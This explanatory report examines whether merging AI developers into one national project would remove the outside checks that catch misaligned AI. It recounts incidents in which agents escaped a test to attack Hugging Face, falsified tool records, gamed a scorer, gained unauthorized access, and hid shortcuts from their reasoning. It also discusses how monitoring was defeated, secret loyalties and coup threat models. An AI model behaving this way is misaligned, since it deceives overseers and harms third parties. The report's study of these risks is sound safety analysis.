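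A national project might also be able to stop but not want to. Barnett and Scher ask what would make such a project realize that its strategy was too dangerous, and they have no ready answer. An advanced misaligned AI might convincingly pretend to be aligned. Stopping might also require the leaders to give up their own power, and the people who set up the project to beat China would press them to continue. The Manhattan Project kept going after its leaders learned that there was no German bomb.

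### How many projects would be best?

Overall, Forethought thinks a merger probably would not reduce the risk of AI takeover by much. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to intensify the race with China, and think regulation could deal with most of the harmful racing among American companies.

Their tentative case against centralization rests mainly on concentration of power. A single project would have no domestic competitors and less reason to sell its best models to the public, and its closeness to the government would make a coup easier. The government could give it a charter that required it to share access and submit to oversight, but a powerful project might later ignore the charter. If there were several companies, each would have to keep offering good products to survive, which is a more reliable protection than a charter.

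They say they could be wrong if regulation fails to slow the companies, if China lacks the chips to speed up, or if a merger turns out to be the only way to secure the weights. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could accept the rest of their comparison and still want a merger if they thought merging would cut that risk by even a fifth.

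In a later comment on the note, one of its authors said they had become more worried about race dynamics. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. Gan's figures fit this fairly well. Going from five companies to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 81% to 53%, and it leaves a second developer to look for the first one's mistakes.

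## What have outsiders caught that AI developers missed?

A second AI developer makes a society safer only if outsiders can find the first one's mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, rival companies, nonprofit evaluators, a British government institute and the victim of a hack all found problems with leading AI models. Often the developer already knew something about a problem, and the outsiders showed that it was bigger than the developer had realized or had told the public.

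### Tests by rival companies

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests for misalignment on the other's public models, in simulated settings and with some safeguards off. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, says no model was severely misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but three other OpenAI models were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) gives the example of detailed instructions for making drugs.

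It is unclear how much of this was new to OpenAI. Anthropic's results are fairly credible because they include one that favoured its competitor. But the exercise covered only models already on sale, and each company had agreed to it.

Rivals can also test each other's models without being invited. The warning that led the US government to restrict Fable and Mythos in June 2026 came from another company. That warning was about guardrails against misuse, which anyone with access to a model can try to get around. Misaligned goals are harder to find from outside, because a model might behave well with customers but badly when it works unsupervised inside the company that built it.

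### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know they were doing this.

Hugging Face did notice the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that its staff first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work. The staff then switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu. Hugging Face could defend itself partly because models from several developers were available, including a model that no American company could withdraw.

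Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that warning signs appeared weeks before the attack, and that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. OpenAI therefore had evidence of the underlying behaviour, but did not act on it in time to prevent the attack. The agents eventually also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

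Afterwards, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found about 700 attackers, not the one or two that people had previously believed were involved. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

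Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the record of what their tools had done. The examples were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But investigations like this rely mainly on transcripts, and these agents had learned to tamper with part of them.

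OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion spread or whether the planned fixes were good enough. It also excluded the message boards used in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not query the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

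They also had too little time to read everything. Semafor reports that they spent six days at OpenAI and that many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens (word fragments). The investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyse the transcripts, even though one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. In one case, the AI analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The investigators saw no sign that this was intentional, but three people with six days might well have missed it if the models had been covering for one another.

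### Flaws in monitoring

Evaluators have most clearly found something new when trying to defeat AI companies' monitoring of their own agents. In March 2026, someone from METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found others. Both companies let the evaluators look for weaknesses in systems that customers never see.

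Developers can discover their own mistakes while preparing evidence for an outsider. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. Claude believed it was in a simulation, but an evaluation company had accidentally connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's staff discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

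The fourth incident came to light before METR had analysed anything. Anthropic might have found it eventually, but the request made its staff recheck a search they had considered finished.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are, and METR reviews those reports. In these reviews, METR mainly evaluates Anthropic's arguments rather than testing the models.

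In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey in which it had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small, and its questions too crude, to show much about the overall risk. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence suggested that the model could not automate research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its reasoning was inadequate and could give false reassurance about a more capable model.

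The October review examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards and alignment training had not persuaded them. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version of the report also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public version did.

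Safety that depends on limited capabilities will not last if the models keep improving, so this is one of the more worrying findings of the year. But the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. They could find weak arguments in it, but were unlikely to find problems that Anthropic's staff had not written down.

METR had much better access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that the speed-up was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and it considered a speed-up of more than two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

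METR's staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic knew about this uncertainty before METR arrived, so METR's contribution was to tell the public about it.

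### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests companies' frontier models. On August 4, 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

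Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the three incidents at Anthropic itself partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier documents, so the institute had found a new example of a known problem, one that affected real computers.

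The institute's tests can also confirm what a company has said. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, reported that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. This was a useful second opinion, but it did not correct OpenAI, and the tests measured the models' abilities, not their goals.

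A state institute has some advantages over a nonprofit, including taxpayer funding and staff who can work with a government's security agencies. It also publishes results, whereas the American government has kept its testing framework secret. But a British institute has little power over an American company that refuses to cooperate, and it has largely depended on voluntary agreements to test models before release.

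### Problems that developers found themselves

Developers made some of the most revealing discoveries themselves. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it penalized a model for taking shortcuts. The penalty accidentally also applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so anyone who read only that reasoning would have thought the training had worked better than it had.

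An outsider using the finished model would have struggled to discover this mistake, because the evidence was in Google's training records. Google chose to publish the mistake, which let other developers check for the same problem.

In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed several of its own mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons did not cover 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. thezvi's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic also disclosed that it had often let its grading of models affect their written reasoning, had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and had once let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources.

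These cases weaken the argument that only outsiders can find serious problems. Developers have the training records, the staff and the time, and a single national project would have them too. But Anthropic took eleven months to fix its filters. Google and Anthropic also made similar mistakes with written reasoning, which suggests that separate companies can overlook the same kind of problem.

Disclosure is also mostly voluntary, so comparisons of who found what omit any mistakes that companies keep secret. A long record of published mistakes may mean that a company is careless or that it is unusually honest, and outside investigations help show which. The Decoder reports that a METR study published earlier in 2026 documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

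### Who decides what outsiders may see?

In every investigation inside a company, the company chose to let the outsiders in. The terms of access improved during 2026, but the companies still set them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders could see | The company's power over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Transcripts, mostly from a single week | Redaction |
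| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's case on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redaction and a veto, neither of which Anthropic used |
| METR staff working inside Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Much of what an employee can see | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
| Four groups of assessors at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Material within a scope agreed with each group | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay |

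Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish than METR. OpenAI lists four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

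Even the best of these arrangements leaves the public with little evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to say that the redactions mattered, so readers at least know that they are taking its word. A company with no rivals would have less reason to hide its methods, but a national project would have China to worry about and would probably redact more.

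Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. An accountant with strong social ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit, and METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them.

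METR's finances are more reassuring. It took no payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for its 2026 investigations, though both supplied free use of their models, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments. Gyges is right that METR cannot force a company to do anything, but it can still be useful. It found vulnerabilities that the companies had missed and publicly contradicted Anthropic. However, a company could narrow METR's access just when the findings became most embarrassing. No federal law would prevent this, and the White House Accord is also voluntary.

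### Staff who resign

Employees know more than any visiting evaluator, and some have resigned and publicly criticized their companies. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), and public attention to AI risk rose sharply. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

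These warnings were about how the companies behave, not about a particular fault that others could check. They are evidence that well-informed people were worried, but the companies' managers have the same information and mostly disagree. More specific warnings are harder to give because employees usually have a duty to protect confidential information.

The rules on what staff may say therefore matter a great deal. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it does not give them a general right to tell the press. Coxon and Robinson could at least explain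 publicly why they had left, whereas the Army forbade Rotblat to tell even his colleagues at Los Alamos why he was leaving.

On October 8, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. A wave of resignations might pressure managers and would free more people to speak. It would also remove many of the employees most likely to notice that a model was misaligned, and those who left would soon know little about what the newest models were doing.

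## Would a democracy with one AI project be as exposed as an autocracy?

Harari's reasons for expecting democracies to resist AI takeover depend on outsiders who look for mistakes. A government that merged its country's AI companies could lose many of the outsiders who now do this, even though it would keep the companies' laboratories, training records and most of their staff.

If a democracy and an autocracy built equally dangerous misaligned AIs, any advantage for the democracy would have to come from the other three steps of exposure: whether the AI gains authority, whether anyone notices in time, and whether people can stop it.

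In most plans for beating China, the government merges the AI developers, makes their work secret and puts it under the executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the officials who answer to them. The table gives the likely effect of each change on its own.

| Check | If the developers merge | If the work becomes secret | If the executive takes command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival developers | Disappear, except abroad | Weaken | Weaken |
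| Outside evaluators | Weaken | Mostly disappear | Weaken |
| Staff | Weaken | Weaken | Weaken |
| Press | Survives | Weakens | Survives |
| Courts | Weaken | Weaken | Survive |
| Legislature | Survives | Weakens | Survives if it controls the money |
| Elections | Survive | Weaken | Survive, unless leaders use the AI to win them |
| States | Survive | Weaken | Weaken |

No democracy has merged its frontier AI developers, so the evidence for these judgements comes mainly from American law and from other secret programmes.

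### Who could still notice a problem?

A merger would remove rival domestic developers. Foreign companies would still exist, but an American national project would be very unlikely to let DeepSeek test its best model. If the companies stayed separate but their work became secret, each would keep its own experts, but those experts could no longer buy access to competitors' models and test them for flaws. Executive command alone would do less damage, though officials could order a company to keep a discovery secret.

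Outside evaluators already work on terms that the companies set. Competition gives them a little leverage, because a company that turns away an evaluator such as METR looks worse if a rival has let it in. A merger would end that leverage. Secrecy would do much more harm, because evaluators would need security clearances, which the government can refuse or withdraw, and could not publish what they found. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that secrecy increases both the risk that people lose control of AI and the risk that a few people gain too much power.

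Researchers who fall out with one AI company can move to another. If the companies merged into one project, these researchers would have to leave frontier research altogether, so speaking up would be riskier for their careers. In a secret project, they could complain to an inspector general (an official who investigates wrongdoing inside a government agency) or to a congressional intelligence committee, but they could go to prison for telling a journalist. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

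Under any arrangement, automation could remove a project's staff, the people most likely to object to a dangerous model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, points out that once AI systems can do AI research, a project's leaders could replace their human researchers.

Newspapers could still publish whatever they learned about the project. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Learning about the project in the first place would be harder. From 2006, a secret court let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. The public found out only in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden told journalists. Prosecutors charged him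 with espionage, but the other checks worked fairly well once the public knew. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the programme, and Congress replaced it within a month.

Seven years would be a long time for a misaligned AI to go unchecked. The phone programme also depended on thousands of people, any of whom could have leaked it, as Snowden did, while a highly automated AI project might depend on very few.

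### Who could still stop it?

A court can act only if someone brings a case. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because it was a separate company with contracts to lose. Merging the AI companies into one project would leave no such company to bring a case. A worried citizen who sued would probably fail. In 2013, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the people suing could not prove that the government had monitored them.

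Secrecy can also keep evidence from a judge. After a military plane crashed in 1948, three widows sued the government, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it would reveal secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1953 without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, contained evidence of poor maintenance and very little about the equipment. Courts would be a much stronger check on an AI project that the executive commanded without secrecy, since judges regularly decide whether a president has obeyed the law.

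Merging AI projects might make oversight easier for Congress, which would have one budget to approve and one director to question. But officials would probably brief very few members on a secret project. Seven legislators knew about the atomic bomb project in 1944, and a president can still limit briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to eight members.

Congress's main power over the executive is its control of funding. It would lose much of that power if private investors funded the project, and private funding was the best solution Harris and Harris heard. Forethought compares a related problem to the "resource curse". Governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to become less accountable to their citizens, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI might too.

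A democracy with one AI project would still hold elections, and voters can remove a president without knowing any secrets. But executive command of the project would still create a danger. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a head of state centralizes AI development and keeps the best AI political strategists for himself. His party wins landslides, he stages a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power to justify emergency rule, and he eventually dissolves the legislature.

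American states could regulate a merged company, but they have much less power over federal work. In 2022, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation for illness. The Court ruled that the law singled out the federal government's contractors. States would still run elections and choose the AI for their own agencies, so a federal AI system could not easily gain authority everywhere at once.

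With all three changes, a democracy would keep most of the bodies that could stop a misaligned AI but very few that could detect one. An autocracy has few of either. A centralized project would therefore make a democracy much more like an autocracy in its ability to detect a misaligned AI than in its ability to stop one, and the democracy's remaining advantage would depend on somebody warning the bodies that could act.

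### How a coup could help a misaligned AI

The comparison so far assumes that leaders would want to know if their AI was misaligned. Forethought's coup report is about leaders who want to escape every check on their power, including their own staff. It describes three routes to a coup, and a misaligned AI could benefit from each.

Even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. AI workforces loyal to a leader could remove that check. A Forethought report describes a scenario in which armed forces hurriedly buy robots during a crisis. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state but are not taught what to do when the two conflict, so they follow some illegal orders. Robots would not have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Tom Davidson, one of the report's authors,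 added in episode 46 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2025) that opponents could not just install their own AI on the robots, because the government would control the hardware.

A leader who had replaced everyone in this way would be safe from human disobedience. But if the robots were misaligned and disobeyed, the leader would be helpless, because no human soldiers would be left to fight them.

A chief executive whose researchers were all AI systems could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model would pass the loyalty to its successors, some of which might eventually run military equipment. A misaligned AI that did AI research could pass on its own goals in the same way, without a chief executive's involvement. Researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models so that tests of the models' outputs miss them, according to *AIs with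 Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper.

Misalignment is probably harder to find than a secret loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that a secret loyalty has to be to somebody, and suggests that there are only about 25 high-priority candidates, such as company heads and senior officials. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them, but they cannot list every goal a model might have picked up by accident. Catching a plotter also removes that plotter, whereas the training process that produced one misaligned model may well produce another.

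A few executives or officials could keep exclusive access to the most capable models, on the grounds that the models are too dangerous to share. They could then use the models to plan a coup or hack into military systems, and hide the models' capabilities by having them underperform in tests. But a misaligned AI that advised only one official would need to deceive only that person, who would have no comparable system to consult for a second opinion. This would recreate inside a democracy the situation that Harari thinks makes dictators vulnerable.

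Forethought thinks a single project makes all three routes easier. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it has the skill to audit its models, and an audit by the project's own AI is unreliable because that AI might be hiding something too. Several developers with similar abilities could have their systems monitor one another in institutions such as the armed forces. With a single supplier, the same flaw or secret loyalty could reach every AI system the government uses.

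Davidson expects automated armed forces to use hundreds of different AI systems, with contractors and officers looking for signs of Chinese interference. He sees this as a large obstacle, at least for a company trying to seize power, because it might be very hard for one AI to gain control of all the systems. A misaligned AI would face much the same problem in an autocracy.

He also told AXRP that China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup, in which the existing ruler uses AI to remove the remaining limits on their power. Rulers in both countries have already completed "the first half or more" of the steps. By that measure, a democracy with a single AI project would still be far from their position.

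### Would a successful coup suggest that alignment had worked?

The coup report warns that plotters might be using an AI that only pretends to be aligned. Their coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power from them.

In an online discussion of the report, Davidson argued that a misaligned AI could "divide and rule" ambitious people. It would offer them chances to gain power, and would gain influence itself each time, as he believes the conquistadors did in the Americas. Plotters would also take risks other people would avoid. They might follow plans they did not fully understand, train an AI to fool every auditor, and get it into the armed forces without proper safeguards.

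Another participant agreed that an attempted coup would be a good opportunity for a misaligned AI. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power, and they could hardly recruit people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the coup. But this participant thought that if an AI took over a country and then handed it to the person giving the orders, that would suggest alignment had worked, and the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower.

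Davidson did not find this convincing. An AI that had found a human leader useful for taking over the United States might keep the leader in place while it gained more power.

The disagreement depends largely on how likely a misaligned AI is to keep the plotter as a figurehead. Suppose that before the coup, the AI is equally likely to be loyal to the plotter or misaligned, and that a loyal AI always hands over power. If a misaligned AI would pretend to hand over power one time in ten, an apparent handover raises the chance that the AI is loyal from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. If it would pretend eight times in ten, the chance rises only to 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56%.

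Davidson's argument is stronger just after a coup, when an AI might still need a human ruler to deal with other governments. If the AI still obeyed years later, when it no longer needed anyone, that would be much better evidence that it was aligned. In either case, the evidence would come too late to help a country decide whether to create a single project. For a country making that decision, a potential coup is one more way for a misaligned AI to gain authority.

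Fear of misalignment might deter some plotters. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and might not accept even a one-in-20 chance that a supposedly loyal AI had its own goals. Davidson replied that companies may be willing to deploy AI widely despite such risks, so a coup plot might not add much risk. But he conceded that plotters would need to get their AI into the armed forces faster than other companies, and that real concern about misalignment would make them hesitate.

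### What happens when five checks become two?

Suppose a pluralistic society has five checks on its AI developers: rivals, outside evaluators, staff, the press and a legislature that questions the developers in public. Suppose also that an autocracy has one check, its own engineers. If the pluralistic society's developers merged in secret, only the staff and a few legislators with clearances would remain as checks.

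There is a 20% chance that a problem falls into a shared blind spot, where every check misses it. Otherwise, each check misses it half the time, independently of the others. If b is the chance of a shared blind spot and n is the number of checks, the chance that the problem escapes them all is:

b + (1 − b) × 0.5ⁿ

- With five checks, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03125 = 22.5%.
- With two checks, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%.
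- With one check, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

The gap between the pluralistic society and the autocracy is 37.5 percentage points. The merger raises the democracy's figure by 17.5 points, which closes 47% of the gap.

The merger could make up for this by making a misaligned AI less likely to be built. If nothing else changes, that chance would have to fall by about 44% to keep exposure the same, because the number it is multiplied by rises from 0.225 to 0.4 (0.225 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 0.56). In the racing models, merging two of three developers lowers the chance that much only under the most favourable assumptions.

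The size of the shared blind spot makes a big difference:

| Chance of a shared blind spot | Escapes five checks | Escapes two checks | Escapes one check | Fall in the chance of building needed to compensate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 25% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 62.5% | 75% | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 85% | 90% | 5% |

The merger closes 7/15 of the gap in every row, because the blind spot shrinks all the differences by the same proportion. But the gap falls from 47 percentage points in the top row to 9 in the bottom one. If outsiders would usually miss the same problems as insiders, a merger has to prevent only a few misaligned AIs to be worthwhile. People who think nobody could detect a well-hidden misaligned AI therefore have more reason to accept a merger, as long as they believe merging would make such an AI less likely.

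*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a reason to expect that rival companies' models would be less help in detecting misalignment than in detecting secret loyalties. One plotter is unlikely to infiltrate every AI company, so if Claude had a secret loyalty, Gemini and GPT could probably help to expose it. Misalignment may affect every company's models at once. If alignment is extremely hard, they will all be misaligned and none will be a trustworthy check on the others, while if it is easy, they will all be fine. Rival developers help most between these extremes, when one company has solved the problem and another has not. Losing rival developers may therefore increase the risk of a human coup more than the risk of AI takeover.

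The example probably understates the risk of the merger in other ways. The two remaining checks would be weaker, because staff could not go to the press and legislators would depend on the project for information. If each check missed 70% of problems outside the blind spot instead of half, the chance of escape would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.49, or 59%, almost the same as the autocracy's. If the checks kept their old accuracy but relied on the project's own AI to examine the project, the blind spot might grow from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of escape would be 55%.

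A misaligned AI could also gain authority more easily from a project inside the state. If its chance of gaining authority rose from 50% to 70%, the chance of building such an AI would have to fall by 60% to compensate, instead of the 44% needed at 50%.

The example may also understate how well an autocracy would catch problems, since it could have several competing developers, as China does. If it had three checks that worked as well as those in the example, a problem would escape them all 30% of the time, less often than in the merged democracy. But the checks would work that well only if the ruler let those doing the checking report bad news freely, which is doubtful.

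### Three possible answers

A democracy with one secret AI project would be as exposed as an autocracy, because courts, voters and state governments cannot stop an AI they know nothing about. A president who got nearly all advice on AI from that project would be in much the same position as Truman, who relied on Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project. If the project's AI took over within days, the public would learn of the danger too late to use the institutions that autocracies lack.

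This argument is persuasive for a fast takeover by an AI in a fully secret project, but much less so for a slow one. Large secret programmes in democracies tend to leak eventually, and people can then act on what they learn.

**Centralization makes the democracy safer.** A merger would end the race among domestic companies and could pay for more safety research. Forethought notes that teams inside one project might still race each other, but a director could restrain them more easily than a regulator could separate companies. Security measures against spies could also keep an AI from copying its weights to computers outside the project. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single project, still accepts that decentralized development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

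Davidson opposes centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. In the online discussion, he guessed that a single project would raise the risk of a human takeover but lower the risk from misaligned AI. He added that people worried about AI takeover should still be wary of pushing for a single project.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* illustrates the trade-off between preventing AI takeover and avoiding concentrated human power. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from the same group, describes the scenario's two endings. In one, misaligned AI escapes all human control. In the other, the government partly nationalizes AI in time to prevent this, but an oversight committee ends up with an extreme amount of power, which the group considers undesirable. A scenario is not evidence that nationalization would work. But leaving AI in private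 hands is dangerous too. Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming no AI takes over first.

This answer is right only if the merger prevents enough misaligned AIs to make up for the checks it removes. That is plausible if the project's purpose is to slow down and study its models, but much less plausible if Congress has funded it to beat China.

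Having only one AI project would probably narrow a democracy's advantage over an autocracy without eliminating it, at least for the kind of project that Americans have proposed. An engineer in a secret American project would have to risk prison to warn the public, but a newspaper could print the warning, legislators could cut off the money, and voters could remove the president. An engineer who took the same risk in an established autocracy might reach nobody with the power to overrule the ruler. The democracy's advantage matters most if a takeover needs months or years.

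Secrecy probably narrows the gap between a democracy and an autocracy more than merging the AI developers does. A merger removes one important check and weakens a few others, while secrecy weakens all of them. A democracy whose only AI developer is an openly run national institute could therefore be less exposed than one with three private companies working under secret orders.

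## Can a centralized project keep independent checks?

A government that merged its AI developers could try to replace the independent checks it lost. Proposals for doing this range from safety rules inside an American project to a company with shareholders all over the world. They differ mainly in who could switch the AI off and whether those people would find out if they had reason to.

### Seven safety features for an American project

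Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AI development, and asks how to make a centralized project less dangerous if it does. The answer is a set of seven safety features:

1. Reporting rules and a dissent channel. Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones.
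2. Pause rules, which let staff stop a training run.
3. A board with legal authority to block dangerous steps.
4. An internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. A division that tracks China's progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights or a coup inside the project. It is separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate how close China was.
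6. A laboratory that develops ways to verify a treaty limiting AI, in case the United States and China later want one.
7. A plan for automated research, with a hard limit on how much AI systems may speed up the work, because people have to review what the systems do.

The first four could replace some of the checks that a merger removes.

Many government agencies let staff register disagreement, but managers at some of them can note it and carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that leads to a decision, like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power stations. Three people with relevant expertise review the concern, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal. The government's Office of Special Counsel has called it "untested" whether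 whistleblower law covers dissent channels. Contractors are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger", but this would be hard to prove about a model that had not yet done anything.

Under the pause rules, even a junior engineer could stop a training run, much as any Toyota production worker can stop the line by pulling a cord. The engineer would go to a single contact person, who would be kept away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final word. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur on the staff could abuse the power to pause training, and mentions a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

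The board would consist of civilians who understand catastrophic AI risks. A supermajority would have to approve a model before pre-training (the first main stage of training), after pre-training, before the project used the model internally, and before the model got any new permissions. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, meaning an argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Nuclear reactor designers have to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a very advanced AI model, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that following these rules would delay AGI.

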